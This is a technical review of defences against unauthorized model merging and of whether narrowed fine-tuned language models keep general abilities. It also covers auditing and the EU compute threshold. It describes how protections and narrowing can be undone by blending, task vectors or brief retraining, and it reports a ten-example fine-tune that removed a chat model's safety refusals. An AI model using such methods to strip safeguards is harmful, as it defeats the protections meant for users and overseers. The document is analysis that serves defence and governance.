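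Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on eight image tasks, also in pairs. They then tried to repair the merges by realigning the weights without data. The averages below are calculated from their published scores for the smallest CLIP model.

| | No protection | PaRaMS | MergeLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged accuracy | 85.1 | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| Merged accuracy after repair | – | 84.9 | 10.9 |

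They claim that MergeLock reduces merged performance by about 95% and that repair recovers only about 5% of the original performance. The averages are close to these figures, at a 93% reduction and a recovery of five percentage points, but recovery varied widely. When they protected the model for house numbers and merged it with the one for handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 12.9%, and repair raised it to 60.8%.

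With Flan-T5, nearly every merge that included a protected model scored 0% on a set of language-understanding tasks. Most of these tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the merged models must have stopped giving valid ones. Repair raised the averages by 2 to 10 points.

PaRaMS offered almost no resistance to repair. Wang and colleagues criticise it for using only reorderings and scalings, which someone who also has the base model can easily reverse. Wei and colleagues had already found this weakness themselves. In their test on a protected house-number model and six other tasks, the merged accuracy was:

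| | Merged accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 84.1% |
| PaRaMS | 7.1% |
| PaRaMS, after repair | 80.3% |
| PaRaMS with 10% of weights deleted, after repair | 64.4% |

In the last row, the defence also sets a random tenth of the protected model's weights to zero. This makes the repair less accurate, but also lowers the protected model's accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%.

Wei and colleagues also tried distillation. They trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the protected model, then merged the copy, which reached 82.3%. They expect distillation to defeat any defence that leaves the protected model working, because the copy learns from that model's answers and does not inherit its altered weights. They consider it impractical because it needs suitable data and takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model.

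MergeLock's low recovery figure applies to the repairs its own developers tried. A separate evaluation, *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026), reports recovering accuracy from merges protected by MergeLock, PaRaMS (with and without the random deletions), and another method, MergeBarrier.

### TRAP²: an update that works only at full strength

PaRaMS and MergeLock have to change a model's complete weights. If a developer publishes only a low-rank adapter, the transformed query weights should be

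(W_Q + ΔW_Q)A = W_Q A + ΔW_Q A

but the adapter file contains only the small update, and the user's copy of the base supplies W_Q instead of W_Q A. The matrices no longer cancel.

TRAP², the method Jang and colleagues propose, builds the protection into fine-tuning instead. It relies on the fact that merging usually changes the strength of each update. The average of N updates is

(1/N)(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_N) = (1/N)ΔW₁ + (1/N)ΔW₂ + … + (1/N)ΔW_N

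so each update acts at 1/N of its trained strength, which is a half when two models are averaged and an eighth when there are eight. TRAP² trains the update to work at strength 1 and fail at other strengths, by minimising

J(ΔW) = L(W₀ + ΔW) − λ · average over s of [w(s) L(W₀ + sΔW)]

Here L is the ordinary loss and s is a strength other than 1. The number λ sets how much the second term counts and is not the scaling coefficient of a merge. Each training step goes as follows.

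1. Compute the loss on a batch of examples with the update at full strength.
2. Pick a random s from a range that leaves out a small margin around 1, and compute the loss on the same examples at that strength.
3. Multiply the second loss by λ and by w(s) = 1/s, and subtract it from the first. The factor 1/s compensates for the weaker training signal at low strengths.
4. Adjust the update to reduce the result.

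Because of the minus sign, the last step lowers the loss at full strength and raises it elsewhere.

Jang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the damage. Suppose that between s and 1, the loss as a function of strength has a second derivative of at least μ, and that its slope at 1 is at most ε in size. Then reducing the strength from 1 to s raises the loss by at least

(μ/2)(1 − s)² − ε(1 − s)

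For an average of two updates, this is μ/8 − ε/2. The training is meant to make μ large, but the bound holds only where the loss keeps curving upwards. The loss can't keep curving upwards indefinitely, because at s = 0 the model is the base, whatever the training did to the update.

### How the defences compare on adapters

Jang and colleagues trained adapters for eight image tasks on the smallest CLIP model. PaRaMS and MergeLock were not designed for adapters, so the researchers made two versions of each that work with them. The table shows the version that performed better on its own, without merging. For the last column, they merged one protected adapter at a time with seven unprotected ones and averaged the accuracy over all eight tasks.

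| | Alone | Merged with seven others |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88.1 | 48.3 |
| PaRaMS | 87.6 | 48.3 |
| MergeLock | 6.3 | – |
| TRAP² | 88.1 | 23.1 |

Unmodified CLIP scores 42.5%. MergeLock therefore ruined the protected model itself, while PaRaMS had no effect on merging. TRAP² preserved the accuracy of the individual adapters and halved that of the merged model.

The merges in the last column used task arithmetic, with the strength chosen on held-out data to favour the person merging. With four other merging methods, TRAP² also reduced accuracy below that of unmodified CLIP. But the unprotected merge was only six points more accurate than unmodified CLIP, so merging had little benefit for TRAP² to remove.

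Wei and colleagues had reported better results for PaRaMS on adapters. In their test with Llama 2, it lowered the accuracy of a merged emotion classifier from 96.1% to 52.7%. The difference may come from how the two groups merged adapters. Wei and colleagues scaled the two thin matrices of each adapter, which disrupts a merge that combines those matrices separately. Jang and colleagues merged the products of the two matrices, where the scaling cancels out.

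TRAP² also works with full fine-tuning. Before merging, the protected models averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for unprotected ones. Protection lowered accuracy after merging from 50.0% to 28.5%.

A merge protected by TRAP² was harder to repair than one protected by PaRaMS, even for someone with examples of the tasks. The better of two repair methods brought an unprotected merge to 73.8% but a protected one to only 49.2%, seven points above unmodified CLIP. These results come from the developers' own tests, and the separate evaluation of PaRaMS and MergeLock did not cover TRAP².

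The only language model in the study was Llama-3.1-8B, with adapters for two sets of mathematics word problems. Used alone, each protected adapter did about as well as an unprotected one. When Jang and colleagues averaged two unprotected adapters, the model correctly calculated a farmer's earnings from selling her ducks' eggs. When either adapter was protected, the averaged model answered the same question with a string of repeated symbols.

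TRAP² makes each training step take 1.72 times as long, and the developer has to tune λ for every dataset. TRAP² can also spoil merges by people who have permission, so Jang and colleagues suggest labelling protected files as intended for standalone use.

### MergeGuard: spreading the skill, then resetting weights

MergeGuard, from Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, applies only to full fine-tunes. It has two stages. The first adds a penalty on large weights to the ordinary loss:

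L_total = L + α Σ ‖θ_ℓ‖²

where θ_ℓ stands for the weights of layer ℓ. The penalty is meant to spread the skill over many small weights instead of a few large ones. The second stage subtracts part of the resulting task vector τ′:

θ_protected = θ′ − βM ⊙ τ′

The mask M leaves out the 10% of layers that matter most to the model's accuracy and selects the most significant 10% of the weights in the other layers. In all the experiments β is 1, and since θ′ − τ′ is the base, this stage resets the selected weights to their base values.

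Unlike PaRaMS and MergeLock, MergeGuard changes what the model computes, which lowered average accuracy on eight image tasks from 94.1% to 92.4%. The abstract puts the loss below 1.5%, but accuracy fell by 4.1 points on car makes and 4.4 on satellite photographs. Another table in the paper gives lower standalone scores for three tasks, including one of 92.2% instead of 97.3%.

The averages below, for merges by task arithmetic with a large CLIP model, are partly calculated from the published scores.

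| | Merged accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 84.5 |
| First stage only | 59.9 |
| Second stage only | 73.6 |
| Both stages | 40.3 |
| PaRaMS | 63.4 |

The two stages worked better together than separately, although on traffic signs and handwritten digits the first stage caused nearly all of the drop in the merged model's score. The protection also depended on the merging method. With plain weight averaging, the merged model still scored 76.6% on car makes, only five points lower than without protection.

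The 63.4% for PaRaMS is hard to reconcile with the results of Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who both found accuracy close to random guessing. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Wei and colleagues also got good protection with a large CLIP model. Implementation or merging settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of defence.

In repair tests, Chen and colleagues raised the merged model's accuracy from 40.3% to 64.6% with one method and to 51.8% with another. The base model scores 65.1% on these tasks, so neither repair made the merged model better than the base.

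MergeGuard also had large effects on language models. Merging lowered a protected Gemma 2 model's score from 69.6% to 1.5% on grade-school mathematics and from 64.0% to 21.3% on programming.

### Whether these methods keep general abilities out

All four methods protect a derivative's skill from people who want to transfer it to another model. But when a developer has narrowed a model on purpose, users may want to keep the derivative and add general abilities to it. None of the four papers appears to test directly whether its method prevents this, so the answer has to come from how each method works and from related experiments.

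Blending with the base is the simplest way to bring general abilities back. PaRaMS and MergeLock should prevent this for full models, since the base still has the original arrangement of weights and the averaging formula applies. There is direct evidence for TRAP². Scaling an update by 1/N is the same as blending the derivative with its base at α = 1/N, and Jang and colleagues found that at a strength of one half, accuracy on the specialty collapsed on all eight image tasks, while ordinary adapters remained fairly stable. A user therefore couldn't get the usual compromise between general abilities and the specialty. MergeGuard's published tests combine the protected model with other fine-tunes, so they don't show what a blend with the base would do.

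Adding a donor's chat vector at full strength differs because it doesn't scale down the protected weights. With PaRaMS or MergeLock, the donor's changes would still be added to weights that now have other functions, so the general ability would probably not transfer, and the addition might also damage the specialty. TRAP² leaves the weights in their usual arrangement and keeps the update working at full strength, so its training objective gives no clear reason why adding one donor this way should fail. The pairwise tests used a strength of 0.8 or interpolated between two adapters, so they didn't cover this case.

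Wei and colleagues came closest to testing such a repair when they merged Llama 2 classifiers with a Llama 2 model trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. PaRaMS lowered the merged model's accuracy from 97.6% to 21.4% on emotions and from 95.3% to 35.8% on tweets. A model damaged this badly probably follows instructions poorly too, but the experiment measured only classification. Chen and colleagues did test instruction-following, and scores fell after merging. But they tested whether existing skills survived a merge, not whether a narrowed model could gain a missing one.

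These defences also have no effect on repairs that don't combine weights. A protected model still runs normally, so its owner can train it further on general data, and none of the papers claims to prevent this. Users can also leave out a separate TRAP² adapter, as they can any other, or send general questions to the base model instead of the protected derivative.

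## Whether a narrowed derivative is a separate system

Defences against merging leave other ways to restore an ability, so a developer who calls a narrowed derivative a limited system needs another reason to expect its limits to hold. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that specialized AI systems have natural limits, but fine-tuned derivatives are a hard test of that argument.

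### Specialized models as bounded services

Drexler wanted to picture advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of the usual single general agent. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources and time. One service might translate and another design spacecraft, and general ability would come from the whole collection.

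He accepted that deep networks are opaque but thought developers could still know roughly what a network can't do. A network can't use information that was absent from both its training data and its inputs. Capacity, training time and computation also cost money, so networks built economically tend to lack abilities that the task doesn't need. Abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, "will be reliably absent".

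Neither reason applies well to a derivative of a general model. The information was in the base model's training data, even if the fine-tuning data left it out. Fine-tuning also usually leaves the number of weights and the running cost unchanged, so a hospital saves nothing by removing poetry from its medical model. Saving money would matter more as a reason if the hospital also shrank the model.

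Drexler had a different argument for translation. A translation system needs broad knowledge, because good translation depends on knowing about sport, history and human motives. It is still bounded, because developers train it to take in text and return the same text in another language. This argument doesn't depend on the system lacking any ability, so it can still apply to a derivative.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, a single general technology was translating, summarizing, writing code and answering medical questions. He thought fine-tuning and prompting still helped keep such models on task, and described the result as "flawed, but bounded".

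### Three claims about a narrow model

People who call a derivative narrow may be making any of three claims:

- Narrow behaviour: as deployed, the model doesn't perform tasks outside its specialty.
- Absence: the model's weights no longer contain the other abilities.
- Unavailability: the model's holder can't obtain those abilities.

A derivative can behave narrowly, lack knowledge its base had, or leave a user unable to obtain that knowledge, and any one of these can be true without the others. A bank's assistant may refuse every question about chemistry while retaining all the chemistry its base learned. A customer who can only send it messages may be unable to reach that knowledge. Another derivative may really have lost its chemistry, but if its base is public, someone who has the derivative's weights can restore the ability within minutes.

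Separability is about unavailability, since it depends on what other weights the holder has. The operations in the table provide evidence for different claims.

| Result | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|
| The unmodified model fails a test or refuses to answer | Narrow behaviour |
| The ability returns when a user leaves out a separate adapter | Unavailability |
| The ability returns after blending with the base or adding a donor's task vector | Unavailability |
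| The ability returns after a very small edit that contains little information | Absence and unavailability |
| Retraining on some old facts brings back other old facts | Absence and unavailability |
| A simple classifier finds the information in the model's features | Absence |

Drexler himself suggested a version of the last test. To find out whether an opaque network contains some kind of information, a developer can train a second system to extract it. This can show that the information is present, but the network may still be unable to use it.

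### The challenge, premise by premise

The argument against treating a derivative as a bounded service has four premises: the derivative keeps most of its base's weights, compatible weights are available, adding them restores general ability, and doing so takes far less compute than retraining.

A derivative largely keeps its base's weights. A separate adapter leaves them untouched, and Shiromani estimates that post-training shifts them in total by about a thousandth of their norm. But a small change in weights can cause a large change in ability. The medical Qwen model stayed close to its base and still lost almost its entire score on grade-school mathematics. Closeness to the base makes weight arithmetic likely to work, but it doesn't show that the derivative still has a given ability. A vision system trained from scratch, the kind Drexler had in mind, has no base weights to keep.

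Whether compatible weights are available depends on the model family and on who is looking for them. For a public Llama or Qwen base, anyone can download the base and many donors. Keeping the base private gives limited protection, since Horwitz and colleagues recovered an unreleased base from several of its LoRA derivatives. A donor whose weights have the right shape may still do more harm than good, as an early OLMo checkpoint's vector did when applied to a late one.

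The evidence is most mixed for the claim that adding weights restores general ability. Blending repaired about three-quarters of the accidental damage in fourteen small derivatives, but no blend of the product recommender with its base was good at both text and recommendations, and tool use almost disappeared in the five-way merges. Whether merging can restore something removed deliberately depends on how it was removed. Anyone who has the subtracted vector can reverse a subtraction exactly, but the effect of merging on models trained to forget is largely unknown.

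The easiest premise to defend is that weight arithmetic takes little compute, although retraining can take little too. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, repeated an attack that trains Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of a new, completely obedient identity. The model's safety score on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model, and the score returned to about 99%. So even if weight arithmetic were impossible, a little ordinary training may be enough to undo a derivative's limits.

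Together, the premises make a good case that the ability is still available when the weights are public and the loss was accidental, but they don't establish that the derivative still contained it.

### The objection from the base model

The main objection to the challenge is that anyone who has the base model already has the general ability. If they merge the base into a narrow model and the result can do mathematics, that ability may have come entirely from the base, so the merge doesn't show that the narrow model had it.

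An extreme case makes the problem clear. For any model with weights θ_narrow and the same architecture as the base,

θ_narrow + (θ_base − θ_narrow) = θ_base

This is true of every such model, including one whose weights are all zero, which cannot do mathematics. Restoring an ability by adding weights therefore does not prove that the model already had it.

A partial blend is less trivial but has the same weakness. The half-and-half blend that restored the medical Qwen model's mathematical ability took half of every weight from the base model, so we can't infer from the result how much of that ability the medical model had retained.

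The objection also holds in practice, because someone who wants general ability can run the base without merging anything. Publishing a narrow derivative of a public base therefore adds no general ability that wasn't already available. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability in the base should examine the base first.

The objection shows that the ability is absent from the derivative's weights. It doesn't support a developer's claim that the ability is unavailable to the holder, because it starts from the fact that the holder already has it. The derivative may be a separate system with truly narrow weights and still place no limit on what its holder can do.

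The objection is weaker when the holder wants both abilities in one model. When asked for an animal's common and scientific names together, a merge of NatureLM-audio and Llama did much better than either model alone. Part of this gain was convenience, since a user could have asked for the two names separately. For a task that can't be split, access to the merge may be much more useful than access to the two separate models.

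### How much an addition could carry

One reply to the objection is based on the size of the addition. A file can't hold more information than its length allows, so if a tiny addition restores a large body of knowledge, most of that knowledge must already have been in the derivative. The sizes below are calculated at 16 bits per number.

| Addition | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full task vector for an eight-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 16 GB |
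| HyperRepair's side network for Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 million | 21 MB |
| Rank-16 LoRA update to one 4096 × 4096 matrix | 131,072 | 262 KB |
| One singular pattern (*s*, *u* and *v*) for the same matrix | 8,193 | 16 KB |
| One vector added to a layer with 4,096 features | 4,096 | 8 KB |

A full task vector is as large as the model, so it could in principle contain everything the recipient gains. The same is true of blending, which brings in a complete set of base weights, and of DG-Hard, which uses the base to undo most of the patterns in an update. Restoring a capability with any of these methods therefore doesn't show whether the recipient had lost it entirely. By contrast, 8 KB is far too little to hold thousands of separate facts.

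The middle of the table is harder to interpret. The side network that Tang and colleagues generate is tiny compared with the model, but its 21 MB could store about 21 million characters of plain text. It could hold a fair amount of new knowledge, and its training included labelled examples of the general subjects. The addition therefore has to be small compared with the ability it restores, rather than with the model.

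That comparison can be difficult because some apparent abilities take very little information to teach. A model that scores 1% in mathematics because it has stopped writing out its working may need only a short instruction to resume. If a small addition fixes this, the addition might have taught the habit from scratch, although the model must still have had the underlying arithmetic. Facts such as a stranger's birthday make a better test because a model can't work them out from a general rule.

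Two controls strengthen the size test. A researcher can add a random change of the same size to check that the direction matters. They can also make the original addition to a model that never had the ability. If that model improves just as much, the ability came from the addition.

### Evidence for lost access

Zheng and colleagues tested for absence in a way that doesn't depend on size. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and company city. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about those same people. When they then trained it on 20,000 unfamiliar people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

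To see whether the facts were gone, they retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. The retraining could change every weight, but it couldn't have supplied the answers, because its data contained no facts about the second half. A model that had lost those facts would therefore have scored near zero. Copies taken from the first 150 steps of training on the new people scored nearly 100%, and copies taken from the end scored 96%.

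Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their view, a model's performance depends on both its knowledge and its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. New training can quickly disrupt the alignment while leaving the knowledge mostly intact.

They also tried to prevent the loss without using old data. Freezing the lowest layers raised accuracy from 11% to 44%, while the other methods, including some based on model merging, reached at most 22%. Retraining had shown that the facts were still there, so a failed merge is poor evidence that an ability is absent.

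Work on existing language models points the same way. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the same knowledge in two forms. Llama-2-7B-Chat had to either complete a sentence, such as "The capital city of Japan is", or follow an instruction to choose the answer from a list. After the model was fine-tuned on six tasks in a row, its accuracy on general questions fell by 10.24 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.93 points in the sentence form. The model seems to have lost some of its ability to follow the instruction, but not the knowledge.

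Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to reverse such losses with very small additions. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task inside a model. To find one, they gave the model worked examples of the task, identified the ten attention heads with the greatest effect on its answers, and added up those heads' average outputs. They then fine-tuned models on a series of new tasks and edited the activations at one layer:

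h_new = h + v_old or h_new = h − v_new

v_old is the original model's vector for the old task, and v_new is the fine-tuned model's vector for the new task. Adding v_old raised scores on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, by an average of 7.3 points. In one model, subtracting v_new raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1.

Subtracting the new task's vector gives the more convincing result. Adding the old task's vector might bring in something useful from the original model, but the new task's vector comes from unrelated examples, and removing it can hardly teach common sense. Both recoveries were partial, since all four original models in the study scored at least 57.9. The researchers also tried five layers and reported the best result, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than if they had chosen the layer in advance.

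### Evidence for erasure

Forgetting can involve both losing access to knowledge and erasing it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) separated the two by looking at how training on new facts changes a model's response to old ones. The invented scores below illustrate the difference for one old question. The model gives the highest-scoring answer.

| | Right answer | Another old answer | A new answer | Result |
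|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5 | 2 | 1 | Right |
| New answers all raised by 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | Wrong |
| The same, with the shift removed | 5 | 2 | 1 | Right |
| After erosion, with the shift removed | 3 | 4 | 1 | Wrong |

In the second row, the model has shifted so far toward new answers that it doesn't give the right old one, but it still ranks the old answers correctly. Removing the shift therefore restores the right answer. In the last row, the ranking among the old answers has changed, so removing the shift doesn't help.

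Palit and colleagues derived the shift in a very simple network. Each fact has a key, a list of numbers that stands for its subject:

k = √c · μ + √(1 − c) · e

The vector μ is common to all facts, *e* is specific to one fact, and *c* sets how much the keys have in common. The first layer turns the key into h = Wk. The specific parts of different keys are nearly perpendicular, so a small training step of size η on the new facts moves *h* for every old fact by about

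−ηc · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error gradient over the new facts. Every old fact moves in the same direction by the same amount, which hides the facts without mixing them up. The part of the weight change responsible for this is a multiple of δ̄μᵀ, a matrix of rank 1. A researcher may therefore be able to undo much of the damage by deleting one pattern from each matrix's update.

Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a public language model, on documents about either invented people or real products, then subtracted the strongest singular component of the fine-tuning update from each weight matrix. In both cases, the model could again recall most of the old facts it had stopped recalling. Subtracting a random rank-1 matrix of the same size had no effect. The subtracted component is much too small to contain the old facts and came from training on new ones, so this is strong evidence that the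 old facts had survived fine-tuning.

The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had learned some of them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new facts, so the edit didn't simply reverse the training.

In a smaller Transformer trained on invented biographies, removing the common shift eliminated the sudden collapse but not the gradual decline that occurred as changes specific to each fact accumulated. When the new answers overlapped with all the old ones, only the gradual decline occurred. How much is hidden rather than erased therefore depends on the training data and on how long training continues. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained language model, and only on factual recall.

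HyperRepair hardly improved one Llama model's general knowledge, so some of that knowledge may also have been erased. This is weaker evidence, because a repair can fail even when the knowledge is still in the model.

These studies mainly cover accidental forgetting, in which training doesn't reward the model for losing old knowledge. Unlearning targets that knowledge directly and might erase more of it. The studies therefore give good reason to doubt that an accidentally narrowed model has lost the knowledge it no longer shows, but they don't settle whether a model deliberately made to forget has lost it.

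### What each operation requires

Whether a holder can restore an ability depends more on the holder's resources than on how much of the ability remains in the derivative.

| Operation | Access to the derivative | Other weights | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a separate adapter | Control of the software that loads it | Base, already in use | None | None |
| Blend with the base | Read and write weights | Base | A few tests to choose α | A few operations per weight |
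| Filter the update (DG-Hard) | Read and write weights | Base | None | Minutes on one processor |
| Add a donor's task vector | Read and write weights | Donor before and after training | A few tests to choose λ | A few operations per weight |
| Rotate a vector from an unrelated model (BiCo) | Read and write weights, run the target's base | Donor before and after training, target's base | A few labelled examples per class | Running and differentiating both base models |
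| Reverse a subtraction | Read and write weights | The subtracted vector, or the original model | None | A few operations per weight |
| Attach a trained adapter | Control of the software that loads it | The adapter | None | A small cost per answer |
| Generate a side network (HyperRepair) | Read and change activations | Base and a generator trained on other derivatives | 150 unlabelled prompts | Under a minute, after costly preparation |
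| Train further | Read and write weights | None | Training examples | Gradient steps |

Of the methods in the table, only further training requires no weights other than the derivative's own. If a developer releases the derivative but keeps every base and donor secret, most of the methods are blocked, but anyone with suitable examples can still train the derivative further. If the developer keeps the derivative's weights secret, outsiders can use none of the methods unless the service lets them upload adapters or order fine-tuning.

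The data column also distinguishes methods that restore an ability from methods that teach it. Leaving out an adapter or blending at a fixed α uses no examples of the lost ability, while further training usually does. The methods that need no examples are likely to matter most to a developer who has only removed an ability from public weights, because people can use them without knowing enough about the ability to write training examples.

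### Open weights and hosted services

The same derivative can have strong or weak limits depending on how its developer provides it.

| How people get the derivative | Who can combine it with other weights |
|---|---|
| Open weights, public base | Anyone |
| Open weights, private base | Anyone who finds a compatible donor or recovers the base |
| Hosted service, operator has only the derivative | The operator, if it finds compatible weights |
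| Hosted service, operator also holds the base | The operator, immediately |

When a narrowed derivative and its base are both public, every ability the base had is still available. The narrowness may still be useful, for example to keep an insurance assistant on topic, but it protects only people who want to keep the model narrow.

A customer of a hosted service, by contrast, can usually change the model's behaviour only through prompts. Researchers have recovered some unlearned knowledge that way, so a hosted model may still reveal abilities that its weights contain. Drexler's view fits this case fairly well because he emphasized controls at a system's boundaries, such as what information it receives and which other services it can use, and the operator of a hosted service can enforce these.

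That boundary doesn't limit the operator, because a company that serves many adapters on one base can turn a narrow assistant into a general one by loading a different adapter. An auditor who tests only the assistant will learn how it behaves and perhaps what its weights contain, but not what the company can do with it. To assess that, the auditor has to ask which other weights the company holds and who may load them.

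Drexler proposed monitoring which services a system uses. If a system that organizes food production starts to use a service for making neurotoxins, that should raise an alarm. An auditor could apply the same idea to a server that holds several models by checking its records of which base and adapter handled each request. This would give a regulator evidence of how well the company had kept to the limits, but only if the records were complete.

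### The EU's compute threshold

A similar question arises in European law about whether a modified model is a new one. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, 2025) and places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines explain when someone who modifies another company's model takes on those duties. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* describes the guidelines as non-binding.

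The basic test is whether the modification causes a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model:

C_modification > C_original / 3

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

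Adding a task vector to an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. The lower fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², more than a trillion times as much. Counting the donor's training as part of the modification would raise the total, but usually not to the threshold, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications of any kind to reach the threshold.

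Most narrowed derivatives therefore fall below the threshold, as do most repairs that make them general again. By this measure, a derivative usually isn't a new model, however narrow its behaviour. For example, neither a hospital that fine-tunes a public model nor a third party that merges the hospital's model with its base triggers the presumption.

The rule is simpler for a company that modifies its own model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning for a specialty, is always part of the same model's lifecycle, and the compute threshold applies only when someone else modifies the model. A company that narrows its own base model therefore still has one model under these guidelines. This fits the technical position, since the company can restore the general version at any time.

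For other modifiers, the threshold can miss a large change. The blend that restored the medical model's mathematical ability took almost no computation. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much new training could have changed a model, but weight arithmetic reuses training that has already been done. Jang and colleagues call the freedom to recombine published weights a "governance gap".

The Commission's broader test might still cover such an edit. Technology's Legal Edge describes the assessment of significant change as case by case, with the compute threshold as a general presumption. On that reading, a regulator could find that a merge that used little compute had created a new model if it greatly changed the model's capabilities. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu presents the threshold more as the dividing line itself, which would leave nearly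 all weight arithmetic outside the provider rules.

The choice of reading affects how much a modifier must do. Someone who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification, including the added data and computation. If the model has systemic risk, they must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission. Under a strict compute test, a person could restore a dangerous ability to a derivative of such a model in minutes and take on none of these duties.
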